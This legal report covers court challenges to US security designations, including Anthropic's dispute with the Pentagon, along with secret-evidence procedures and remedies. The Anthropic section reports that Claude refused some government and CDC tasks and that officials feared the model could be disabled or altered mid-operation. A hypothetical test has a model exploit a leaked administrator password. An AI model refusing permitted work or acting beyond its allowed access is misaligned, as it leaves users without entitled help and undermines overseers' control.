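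Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, did better. In January 2021 the Pentagon put it on a list of companies with alleged military ties, which would soon have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon cited the company's investment in 5G and AI, and an award its founder, Lei Jun, had received from a Chinese ministry for helping to build socialism. Judge Rudolph Contreras, of the federal district court in Washington, noted that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award and that ordinary consumer electronics increasingly use 5G and AI. He found that the Pentagon had probably failed to show the kind of affiliation the statute required. In May he blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company, for similar reasons.

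Contreras was also somewhat sceptical that serious security interests were at stake, because the Pentagon had barely used the power in two decades. Of the companies in the table, only Xiaomi and Luokung clearly escaped the restriction they had challenged. Congress had by then written a replacement for the Pentagon list, and in 2024 it widened the grounds for adding companies to the new list.

### Stigma-plus: why Hesai won and DJI did not

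The Pentagon updates the replacement list each year. A listed company cannot contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, and it loses access to some Department of Energy grants and loans. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit decided challenges from two listed companies, the drone maker DJI and the lidar maker Hesai. Lidar sensors measure distances with light, and Hesai makes them mainly for self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems.

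Both companies argued that the Pentagon should have heard from them before listing them. Due process protects only liberty and property, and a damaged reputation alone counts as neither. Under the stigma-plus test, a company must show that its reputation was damaged and that either the government took away a benefit to which it had a legal right or the stigma is so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade.

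The legal-right version goes back to *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971). A police chief posted notices in a town's liquor stores forbidding alcohol sales to one woman for a year. The Supreme Court held that she should have had a hearing first, because the notices both disgraced her and took away a right that other residents had.

Hesai relied on this version. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the court accepted that the label harmed Hesai's reputation and that federal law automatically excluded the company from certain contracts. The government objected that Hesai had not named a contract it wanted, but Judge Garcia wrote in the opinion that losing the right to be considered for contracts was enough.

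The Pentagon therefore had to give Hesai notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, at least in writing, before listing it. Officials could postpone these steps only if they showed a specific need. The Pentagon said that companies with advance warning might hide their ties to foreign governments, but its earlier listing of Hesai had already given the company that warning. Hesai also did not have to show that its reply would have changed the decision. Since the new listing rested partly on evidence that Hesai had not seen, the judges could not assume that a reply would have made no difference.

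DJI argued only that the stigma had shut it out of its trade. Garcia's opinion in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) rejected that argument because DJI, the world's leading drone maker, had lost some large customers but still sold drones worldwide. Hesai had won its case because of the contract ban, which applied to DJI too, but DJI had forfeited that argument by not developing it on appeal. The two companies were on the same list but got opposite rulings within four days, largely because their lawyers had argued the same constitutional right differently.

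The court deferred heavily to the Pentagon on the evidence. A news article had described the benefits that came with an official recognition of DJI's technology, and the court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to infer that DJI received Chinese subsidies and tax breaks. The court also refused to make the Pentagon explain why it had not listed Volkswagen or Nissan, which DJI said had the same recognition.

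DJI did win one point when the D.C. Circuit sent back the issue of how the company contributed to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation on that issue, and the trial judge had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. The D.C. Circuit did not accept those reasons because the Pentagon had not given them itself.

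Both companies stayed on the list. The Pentagon had listed them again in June 2026, this time publishing its reasons, and the court left Hesai's earlier listing in force while officials corrected the procedure.

*Hesai* matters to AI developers because a public label combined with automatic exclusion from government work is what officials used against Anthropic.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

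Defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

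On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

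The formal paperwork followed on 3 March under two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 applies to sensitive national-security systems, and section 4713 of title 41, part of the 2018 supply-chain law, applies to information technology more broadly. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit can review a section 4713 exclusion.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" in his announcement, and the Pentagon had complained in its risk memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

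The government replied that it would have acted the same way over Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms even if the company had kept quiet. Lin did not believe this. The two restrictions had been in place for about two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and no official had recorded a supply-chain concern. The government also said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, which suggested that it would have acted even if the company had signed.

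Lin followed *Hesai* on due process, finding that the label and the bans met the stigma-plus test and that the government had shown no emergency. A hearing would also have been useful, because Anthropic could have answered, even in a letter, the memo's warning that it could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The company's evidence, which the government did not contradict, was that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

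Lin also held that the Pentagon had misread section 3252. She read its reference to sabotage by an "adversary" as meaning covert acts, and thought arguing openly about a contract was nearly the opposite. Many software suppliers could hide something harmful in an update, but the government's only reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

The Pentagon did not follow even its own rules. The statute required officials to tell Congress which milder measures they had considered, but Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed none. The regulations required the department's intelligence chief to assess the risk, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, assessed it instead. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth to ban contractors from unrelated dealings with the company.

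Anthropic lost one significant argument, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not identified a clear limit that he broke.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, found "ample support" for the view that Claude presented a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. A recent dispute over a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would follow instructions.

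The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not to its support for AI regulation. It rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told the company its decision and reasons, then given it a fair chance to respond. Section 4713 allows the response to come after the decision in urgent cases. Anthropic used this procedure, and on 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, as Foretek reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026). The court reviewed the June decision together with the original one.

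Judge Henderson dissented. At oral argument in May, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Technology companies worry about how far the ruling reaches. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

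The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, defends the broader view of risk. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology endangers military operations even if it never intends sabotage.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three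 major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

For now, the two rulings can operate together. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the broader bans, which covered civilian agencies and contractors' private business.

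### Why the two courts disagreed

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the two statutes. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. An American supplier that openly refuses a contract term is hard to call an adversary, but it certainly falls within "any person". Section 4713 also has its own exception for urgent cases. However, both statutes list sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions before a more general verb. Courts often read the last item in such a list as similar to the others, so a judge could have limited section 4713 to hostile acts as well.

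The courts also reviewed different decisions. Lin reviewed two social-media announcements and a government-wide ban, which the Pentagon's four-page memo could not justify. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the narrower exclusion, and by September Anthropic had received the Pentagon's answer to its objections. This helps explain why the majority was satisfied with the later procedure, but it does not show that the Pentagon had to act in March before hearing from Anthropic. The questions that the same judges had found difficult in April included what counts as urgent, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

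Still, the judges drew opposite conclusions from some of the same facts. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin gave this little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority counted refusals of government tasks as evidence of risk. On the overseas operation, Lin noted that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use but had done nothing to stop it, and that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company had no objection. The majority focused instead on the Pentagon's uncertainty.

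This last difference is mostly about how far judges should defer to the government on security. Lin accepted that they owe it deference, but she looked for a concrete reason to expect sabotage and found none. The majority asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. It considered balancing a new technology's risks to be the Secretary's responsibility, and held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (D.C. Circuit).

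The majority has a point that a weapon or planning tool that may refuse an order is a problem for an army, however friendly its maker. But the Pentagon could have dealt with most of that problem by ending the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to another supplier. The government told Lin that ending the contract would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. That reason was not in its memo, and Lin pointed to ordinary procurement rules that also cover subcontractors.

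### When security is not the real reason

Lin also found signs of pretext. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote the memo justifying it on Monday, and Hegseth signed the determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Days before calling Anthropic's product a danger, Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply it.

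The explanation also changed during the lawsuit. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A second declaration a week later discussed only the risk of harmful updates.

Courts rarely find that the government's stated reason is a pretext in security cases. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on entry from several mostly Muslim countries 5–4, although President Trump had called for a ban on Muslims as a candidate. The majority asked only whether security could reasonably explain the policy. In 2022 the Court held that officials may prefer an outcome before they begin their analysis. The officials in that case had then spent several weeks reconsidering. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a retaliation claim by federal employees' unions because the hostile remarks appeared in a sheet of talking points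 and not in the executive order.

Lin distinguished the Ninth Circuit case because the President and Hegseth had expressed their hostility in the orders. Future challengers can't rely on officials being so open. If an official waited a few weeks, commissioned a proper risk assessment and left out the insults, the same motive would be much harder to prove.

### Do companies win on procedure?

The eleven rulings partly support the idea that procedure is a company's best argument. In six of them, a company claimed that it should have had a hearing, or a better one. Ralls, Hesai and Anthropic (in California) won on that claim, while China Telecom, DJI and Anthropic (in Washington) lost. Procedural claims are therefore far from certain to succeed, and they are weakest when the agency has already given the company some chance to respond.

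Disputing the threat has worked less well, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Judges often stop once they find one good reason to rule for a company. In *Hesai*, the missing hearing was enough, so the court did not examine the Pentagon's evidence. A thin record can also be hard to distinguish from a weak threat. Contreras and Lin both doubted that the government had a serious security concern, though they did not declare Xiaomi and Anthropic harmless.

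Some victories led to better-prepared restrictions. TikTok defeated President Trump's order in 2020, largely because the order exceeded his statutory powers, but later lost its challenge to a law that Congress had written to restrict the app. Hesai's suit led the Pentagon, before any judge ruled, to withdraw its first listing of the company in October 2024 and replace it the same day with one that gave more reasons and evidence. The Pentagon published reasons in June 2026 partly because Congress had begun to require them.

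A company that wins in court may feel it has gained little if the government lists it again. But published reasons give the company specific claims to disprove, and delay is also valuable. TikTok, for example, kept operating in the United States for more than four years between its first victory and its defeat.

Eleven rulings are too few to support firm percentages, and they are not a random sample. They exclude companies that settled early or never sued, and four concern Pentagon lists of Chinese companies. Every challenger except Anthropic was foreign or had foreign owners. Judges may find a threat more believable when a rival government could give the company orders, and an American developer can often make stronger free-speech claims.

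Most of these disputes were about who might control a product. A safety order against an AI model would depend more on what the model can do, which a laboratory can test. A developer with good test results of its own might therefore dispute the danger more easily than Huawei or TikTok did, provided it could see the government's evidence.

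## What happens when the evidence is secret?

A developer can dispute a government test only if it knows what the laboratory tested and how. In the hypothetical suspension case, the results are classified. Under current US law, the judge can read them, but the developer probably can't. Britain, the European Union and Canada try to give the affected party a better chance to respond, though none of their systems was designed for engineering disputes.

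### What officials would want to hide

Regulators of AI models will rely on several kinds of sensitive information, and the right protection depends on who could misuse it.

Intelligence sources need the most protection. Suppose an intercepted message shows that a foreign hacking group plans to use the model. If the group learned of the interception, it would change how it communicates. The developer needs to know what the government infers from the message, but not how the government got it. Sometimes, though, disclosing even the inference would point to the source.

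Publishing details of a dangerous capability, such as prompts that make a model help design a pathogen, could cause harm. The developer already has the model and needs the prompts to repair it, so a court can seal the filings and close the hearing to the public while still admitting the developer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly lets people who contest a licence see unclassified security details about power plants if they need them for their case and pass a background check.

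Sealing a court file doesn't protect information that is already public. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Defence lawyers obtained security clearances to read the secret filings, and physicists testified that a reader could work out much of the design from an encyclopaedia article. The judge blocked publication anyway. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar details.

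The developer is the party most likely to misuse unpublished tests. If it trained its next model on the questions, a good score would prove nothing. An agency could still release the results, the test settings and a few retired questions.

The evidence may include trade secrets, for example when a regulator compares the model with a rival's unreleased one. US courts usually issue a protective order that lets a company's outside lawyers and experts, but not its staff, see the rival's secrets. The same kind of order could protect the developer's own secrets if the hospital sued.

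A single laboratory report might contain all of this. If officials classify the whole report, the developer loses access to test settings that it could safely have seen.

### What a US agency must disclose

The main American precedent is *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (D.C. Circuit, 2001). The State Department had listed an Iranian opposition group as a foreign terrorist organisation, along with a council it considered an alias of the group. The listing blocked their bank accounts, and neither had been given a chance to respond. The government argued that several officials had to consult each other before a listing and that Congress got advance notice. The court replied that notifying other parts of the government was no substitute for notifying the party concerned.

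The court required the department to give notice, hand over the unclassified evidence and accept at least a written reply before listing anyone, unless it could show a particular need to wait until afterward. The department could still show the classified evidence to the judges alone. In this case the classified evidence helped the challengers, though the council never learned what it was. The judges drew on it to find that the council had enough of a presence in the United States to claim constitutional protection.

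The new procedure did not get the groups off the list. In May 2003 the Secretary of State left the council's designations in place (D.C. Circuit, 2004). The D.C. Circuit (2003) also found that the department had treated the opposition group constitutionally. The group won again in the D.C. Circuit in 2010, in a case where the department had supplied an unclassified summary only after making its decision.

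The 2010 opinion left open whether a listing can stand if it depends critically on evidence that the listed party never saw. No earlier terrorism case had decided this, because the unclassified evidence had always been enough. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the same court upheld the revocation of two Saudi pilots' licences on classified grounds, but the pilots were foreigners living abroad and had a weaker claim to constitutional protection. An American developer whose model went offline because of a classified test would have a good argument that the question is still open.

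In Hesai's case, Garcia followed the 2001 ruling, and the supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic divides the evidence similarly. Under section 4713, the notice to a supplier must give the information behind the proposed exclusion only as far as security and law-enforcement interests allow. If the supplier goes to court, section 1327 entitles it to the unclassified record, except for privileged material. The government gives classified information, privileged law-enforcement files, and material from foreign-intelligence surveillance to the judges alone. The statute does not provide for a summary of the secret evidence or for a lawyer with security clearance to contest it.

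### The classified filings in TikTok

In 2024 the Justice Department defended the TikTok law with sworn statements from intelligence and FBI officials. It blacked out long passages in the copies that TikTok received and asked the D.C. Circuit to read the full versions privately. TikTok objected and proposed, as a fallback, that the court appoint a special master, a neutral person to manage the secret evidence.

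The D.C. Circuit decided the case on the public record, so it didn't have to settle the dispute. The Supreme Court also declined to consider the secret filings. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad of this, because secret evidence in court raises obvious constitutional concerns.

Both courts could avoid the problem because the public evidence was enough. Nobody disputed that TikTok collected a great deal of data or that its parent company was subject to Chinese law. A court reviewing the suspension of a model might not be able to avoid the problem if a classified test was the only evidence that the repair hadn't fixed the fault.

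### Two American tools that don't fit

The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit altogether. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it even from the judge. The report became public decades later. It described poor maintenance but contained few details about the secret equipment on board.

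In the terrorism cases, the government relied on material that only the judges saw, but under the privilege, neither side can use the evidence. An AI regulator that invoked the privilege over its laboratory tests would therefore have to defend the suspension without them, so regulators will usually prefer to show the tests to the judge.

The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 is fairer, but it covers only criminal trials. A judge can approve an unclassified substitute for secret evidence if it leaves the defendant about as able to mount a defence as the original would. If the government refuses to disclose what the defence needs, the judge can dismiss the charges. The threat of dismissal works because the government wants the trial to go ahead. In a challenge to a suspension order, the developer is suing, so dismissing the case would reward the government for its secrecy. A comparable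 rule for AI would have to let the judge lift the order instead.

Outside the criminal courts, Congress has written a rule on secret evidence for deporting foreigners suspected of terrorism. A special court hears these cases. It received its first in July 2026, 30 years after Congress created it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Alien Terrorist Removal Court* (2026). Under the U.S. Code's *Removal hearing*, the government must write an unclassified summary of its secret evidence, and the judge must find that the summary lets the person prepare a defence. If the judge rejects both the summary and a revised version, the hearing normally ends.

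As an exception, the case continues without a summary if the judge finds that the person's presence and the summary itself would each probably cause serious and irreparable harm. Permanent residents, but not other foreigners, then get a "special attorney", who can read and challenge the secret evidence but faces at least ten years in prison for passing it on.

### Britain's special advocates

British courts face more of these cases and have a fuller procedure. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court held that judges could not hear secret evidence in an ordinary damages claim unless Parliament allowed it. Parliament allowed it in the Justice and Security Act 2013, which created a closed material procedure for civil cases in the senior courts. The UK government's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired High Court judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, explains how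 the procedure works.

The court must first declare the case suitable for a closed procedure, either on its own initiative or at the request of a minister or another party. The judge must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose material that would damage national security, and that using a closed procedure would serve the fair and effective administration of justice. Trade secrets and test questions would not qualify on their own.

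The Attorney General then usually appoints a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the excluded developer's interests without being its lawyer. The advocate can talk freely with the developer and its lawyers until the government serves the secret evidence. After that, the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them, and the government sees the proposed message and can object. The developer may still send the advocate information, but the advocate can do little more than acknowledge it. When there are two advocates, the government sometimes serves the evidence on only one at first, so that the other can keep talking to the developer.

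Next, the advocate argues for disclosing as much as possible. The two sides negotiate over redactions and "gists", short summaries that convey a point without its sensitive details, and the judge decides any remaining disputes. If the judge rejects a claim to secrecy, the government can still withhold the document, but the judge can stop it from relying on the document or make it concede the point at issue. At the closed hearing, the advocate can cross-examine witnesses and call evidence. Finally, the judge writes an open judgment and, where necessary, a secret one.

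### What the review found

Ouseley counted 54 applications in the first five years, most of them successful. He concluded that the procedure had largely achieved its aims and helped both sides. Campaigners against arms sales to Saudi Arabia, for instance, won in the Court of Appeal because of closed material that the older rules would have excluded. He rejected showing secrets to a party's own lawyers in confidence, because they couldn't take instructions on what they had read and might reveal it by accident.

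He also found serious practical faults. Special advocates lacked trained support staff and secure facilities, especially in Northern Ireland. They had no proper role in settlement talks, although many more damages claims settled than Parliament had expected. Disclosure alone could take months, longer than a 90-day AI order would last.

The advocates were harsher. UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021) reports that thirty-three of them, who together had worked on every case under the Act, made a joint submission to Ouseley's review. They said a closed procedure can never be fair, only less unfair than the alternatives, and they thought the government had little incentive to move quickly. Advocates had complained in 2011 that, whatever the rules said, they had no practical way to call evidence of their own.

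In its May 2024 response to the review, the UK government maintained that the procedure properly balances open justice and national security. McCullough (2024), a leading special advocate, complained in *Washed-up* that ministers had rejected important recommendations and accepted others without dates or concrete steps. He refused new appointments until ministers acted. The system depends on a small group of cleared specialists and will struggle if they stop volunteering.

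Apple's dispute with the Home Office shows how slow a challenge involving secret evidence can be for a technology company. A 2016 surveillance law lets ministers secretly order a company to keep the ability to hand over users' data. Apple first sued in early 2025, before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which has its own rules on secrecy. At the September 2026 hearing described by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the judges sat first in public, then with Apple but without the campaign groups that had also sued, and then without Apple or the groups. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for whoever was excluded.

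The Home Secretary said that even confirming the order's existence would harm national security. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) reports that the tribunal rejected this claim in November. Newspapers had quoted apparent government sources on the order, and the Home Secretary had produced no assessment showing damage from earlier disclosures in the case. The judges were willing to test a claim to secrecy against common sense, but they will not hear the main argument, on whether the order is lawful, until 2027.

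### A minimum that secrecy cannot remove

A special advocate can't make up for a client not knowing what the accusation is. In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords considered control orders, which confined terrorism suspects to their homes for much of the day. It held that each suspect must receive enough information about the allegations to give his special advocate effective instructions, even if disclosure would harm national security. The Home Secretary revoked AF's order rather than disclose more.

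This minimum doesn't apply to every case. In *Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court allowed less disclosure to a Home Office employee who had lost his security clearance. But in 2015 the Court of Appeal applied the *AF* standard to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial system. An order to withdraw a company's main product looks more like the bank's case than Tariq's.

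EU law treats the grounds for a decision differently from the evidence behind them. Britain used secret evidence to bar ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen, from returning. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that the state must always tell him the essence of the grounds, but could withhold the evidence if disclosing it would harm the state's security. Six weeks later, in *Kadi II*, the court ruled for a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen. It held that EU judges must check for themselves that at least one of the reasons has a solid factual basis, and must do so without any evidence the authorities refuse to show them.

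In 2007, Canada's Supreme Court struck down a system for detaining and deporting foreigners because nobody could challenge the secret evidence on their behalf. Parliament responded by creating special advocates to do this. In *Harkat* (2014), the court upheld the new system but required that the person receive an "incompressible minimum" of disclosure. It also encouraged judges to let advocates who had read the secret file speak to the person. A 2024 law extended closed hearings to court challenges against many other federal decisions and lets the judge appoint a special counsel.

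### The suspension order under each system

Suppose the classified file contains an intercepted message about a foreign group's interest in the model and the laboratory's report that the model repeated the attack in 18 of 20 attempts. According to an appendix to the report, the testers had switched off the safeguards. The developer suspects this but can't prove it.

| System | What the developer would probably learn | Who could contest the rest |
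|---|---|---|
| United States | The unclassified evidence, and that secret evidence exists | Nobody; the judge reads it alone |
| Britain, with the *AF* minimum | That the model repeated the attack in tests, and probably that the safeguards were off | A special advocate, who could no longer consult the developer freely |
| European Union | That the agency relies on tests showing the model can repeat the attack | Nobody on the developer's side; judges must verify the facts |
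| Canada | Enough to know and answer the case, probably including the settings | A special counsel if the judge appoints one, who could ask to consult the developer |

The American developer could tell the judge to look for the safeguard settings, but it would be guessing. A judge who didn't understand the appendix might accept the government's account of it. The British advocate could collect the engineers' questions before receiving the file and would know to check the settings. The developer wouldn't need to see the intercepted message in any of the four systems.

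### A lawyer without an engineer

Special advocates are good at spotting an informer with a grudge or a document that contradicts a witness, but a flaw in a software test is harder for a lawyer to see. Suppose the safeguards were on, but the laboratory had left an administrator's password in a file on the practice network, and the model found it in 17 of the 18 successful attacks. The success rate in the report would still be 18 out of 20. An engineer reading the logs would notice the password quickly, but the special advocate would need permission to show them to an engineer. The developer's engineers could not warn the advocate about this mistake, because they would not know how the laboratory had built the network.

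**Cleared lawyers** chosen by the developer would at least know its product and its arguments. American lawyers for Guantánamo detainees already read classified evidence that they can't share with their clients. But the executive controls clearances. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend the clearances of lawyers at several firms he considered hostile, and trial judges struck down four such orders. A statute could require an agency to accept any lawyer who already holds the right clearance, unless the agency gives the judge a specific reason to refuse.

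Technical experts with security clearances would do the most to catch errors like the password. The developer's own engineers are the obvious choice, and some AI companies already employ people with clearances. These engineers could safely see capability details, since they can run the model themselves. Test questions are riskier to share, so the court could show them to only one or two engineers, on condition that they don't work on training for a fixed period. If the evidence includes intelligence or a rival's secrets, the developer could choose an independent expert from a list of people with clearances.

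A court-appointed adviser could explain the logs to the judge. A 2015 law already lets the US surveillance court call on outside experts in communications technology. But an adviser who answers a judge's questions has less reason to look for mistakes than an expert who works for the developer, and a judge who knows little about AI testing may not ask about passwords.

Unclassified summaries cost the least and should come with every order. The regulator would write one and a judge would check it. For an AI test, a useful summary would state:

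- which version of the model the laboratory tested, and when;
- whether the safeguards were on, and what tools the model had;
- how many attempts it made, and what counted as success;
- the result.

None of these facts would normally show anyone how to carry out the attack. The terrorism court's timetable would be too slow, because its three 15-day stages take 45 days, which is as long as a provisional order lasts under the July FRONTIER Act. An agency that has just run the test could write the summary in a day. But a summary would not reveal the stray password, so the developer would still need an expert who can read the logs.

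Occasionally even a short summary would expose a source. A court could then let the first order stand on evidence that only the judge and a cleared expert for the developer have examined. At the first renewal, the agency would have to supply the summary or justify the order without the secret evidence.

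## What can a court order when a regulator has broken the law?

A court that finds a regulator broke the law must then choose a remedy. Some remedies cancel the agency's decision, while others leave it in force until officials correct their mistake, so a developer can win its case and still have its model kept offline. Remedies also differ in whom they protect, which matters most when one company challenges a rule that covers a whole industry.

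### The remedies and whom they bind

| Remedy | What the court does | Whom it binds or protects |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | States the parties' legal rights | The parties, though ignoring it is not in itself contempt of court |
| Injunction | Orders officials to do something or to stop | The officials it names; since 2025 it has generally protected only the plaintiffs |
| Vacatur | Cancels the rule or order | Everyone, in most courts' view |
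| Remand without vacatur | Tells the agency to correct its error | The agency; the rule or order still binds everyone it covered |
| Stay under section 705 of the APA | Suspends the rule or order during the case | Usually everyone it covered |
| Order to act | Sets a deadline for an overdue decision | The agency, which can still decide either way |

Vacatur cancels a decision but does not require officials to do anything, so an agency that soon issues a similar order is not in contempt. An injunction requires or forbids specific actions by officials, and a judge can punish them for disobeying it.

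An order to act has the narrowest effect. In 2009 the EPA agreed to start work on stricter limits for lead dust, but eight years later it had not proposed any. The Ninth Circuit gave it 90 days to propose a rule. If an AI regulator missed a legal deadline for deciding on a model, a court could similarly order it to decide, but could not normally order it to approve the model.

### *Trump v. CASA*

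Until 2025, district judges sometimes issued universal injunctions, which blocked a federal policy for everyone in the country. Three judges used them against President Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such injunctions probably exceed federal courts' powers. It did not decide whether the citizenship order was lawful.

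Justice Barrett based her reasoning on the history of injunctions. They come from equity, a set of remedies that England's Court of Chancery developed for cases the ordinary courts could not resolve fairly. The Judiciary Act of 1789 gave federal courts power over suits "in equity". Barrett interpreted that power as covering only remedies similar to those Chancery granted at the time, which normally protected only the parties to the case.

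The challengers compared universal injunctions to the "bill of peace", an old procedure for settling the rights of a group, such as a lord's tenants, in one suit. Barrett replied that those groups were small and that the result bound every member, win or lose. She considered the class action the modern equivalent of the bill of peace.

A court can still give the plaintiffs "complete relief", even if other people benefit. Barrett's example was a neighbour who plays loud music at night. The only workable order is to turn the music down, which helps the whole street, although only the plaintiff can enforce it. A court may give less than complete relief, but not more. An injunction protecting a pregnant plaintiff's own child was enough to give her complete relief. The plaintiff states argued that they needed a nationwide order because families move between states, and the Supreme Court left that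 issue to the lower courts.

Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that constitutional guarantees would now mean little for anyone who had not sued. But the majority expressly left open whether the APA allows vacatur for everyone, and it did not forbid nationwide class actions. Sohoni (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, counts vacatur and class actions among several ways plaintiffs can still get broad relief.

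### What courts have done since

Courts still issue nationwide injunctions, but less often. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with such injunctions in the five months before the decision and 16 in the following year. The President also issued fewer executive orders in the later period, so *CASA* may explain only part of the decline. Of the 34 earlier injunctions, 14 were still in force a year later. Courts had thrown out five, only one of them partly because of *CASA*.

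Some plaintiffs turned to class actions. In Maryland, challengers to the citizenship order amended their case and won an injunction for a nationwide class. Justice Alito had warned in *CASA* that universal injunctions would "return from the grave" if judges approved such classes too easily. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Barbara* that the citizenship order was unconstitutional. The ruling ended that dispute but did not settle what courts may do under the APA.

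Trial judges have mostly continued to use vacatur. Crowell & Moring's *APA relief may blunt justices universal injunction ruling* cites two Washington judges who held within a week of *CASA* that it did not restrict vacatur. A federal court in Maine later agreed in a case brought by the American Hospital Association, according to JD Supra's *Universal Vacatur in Transition*.

Judges have also used section 705 broadly. In August 2025 a Maryland judge suspended nationwide seven parts of a rule on health-insurance enrolment. A court vacated most of the rule the following June (Parduhn, 2026, *Judge vacates most of controversial 2025 ACA enrollment, eligibility rule*). The victory was incomplete because Congress had put many of the same provisions into a statute, which a court can't vacate under the APA.

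The legal dispute is about the APA's instruction to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Supporters of universal vacatur think this means cancelling the action, which Notice & Comment points out courts have done for decades. Opponents think it only tells judges to disregard an unlawful rule when deciding the case before them. Administrations of both parties have questioned universal vacatur. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* notes that the Supreme Court left the issue unresolved in *United States v. Texas* (2023).

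The Supreme Court may soon resolve the dispute over universal vacatur. *Texas Medical Association v. HHS* (2026) concerned a rule on surprise medical bills. In August the full Fifth Circuit upheld universal vacatur of two provisions and reversed it for a third, according to Mealey's *En Banc 5th Circuit Nixes Part Of Agencies' No Surprises Act Rule* (2026). In October the government asked the Supreme Court to review the remedy. Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026) gives a 76 per cent chance that the Court will take the case.

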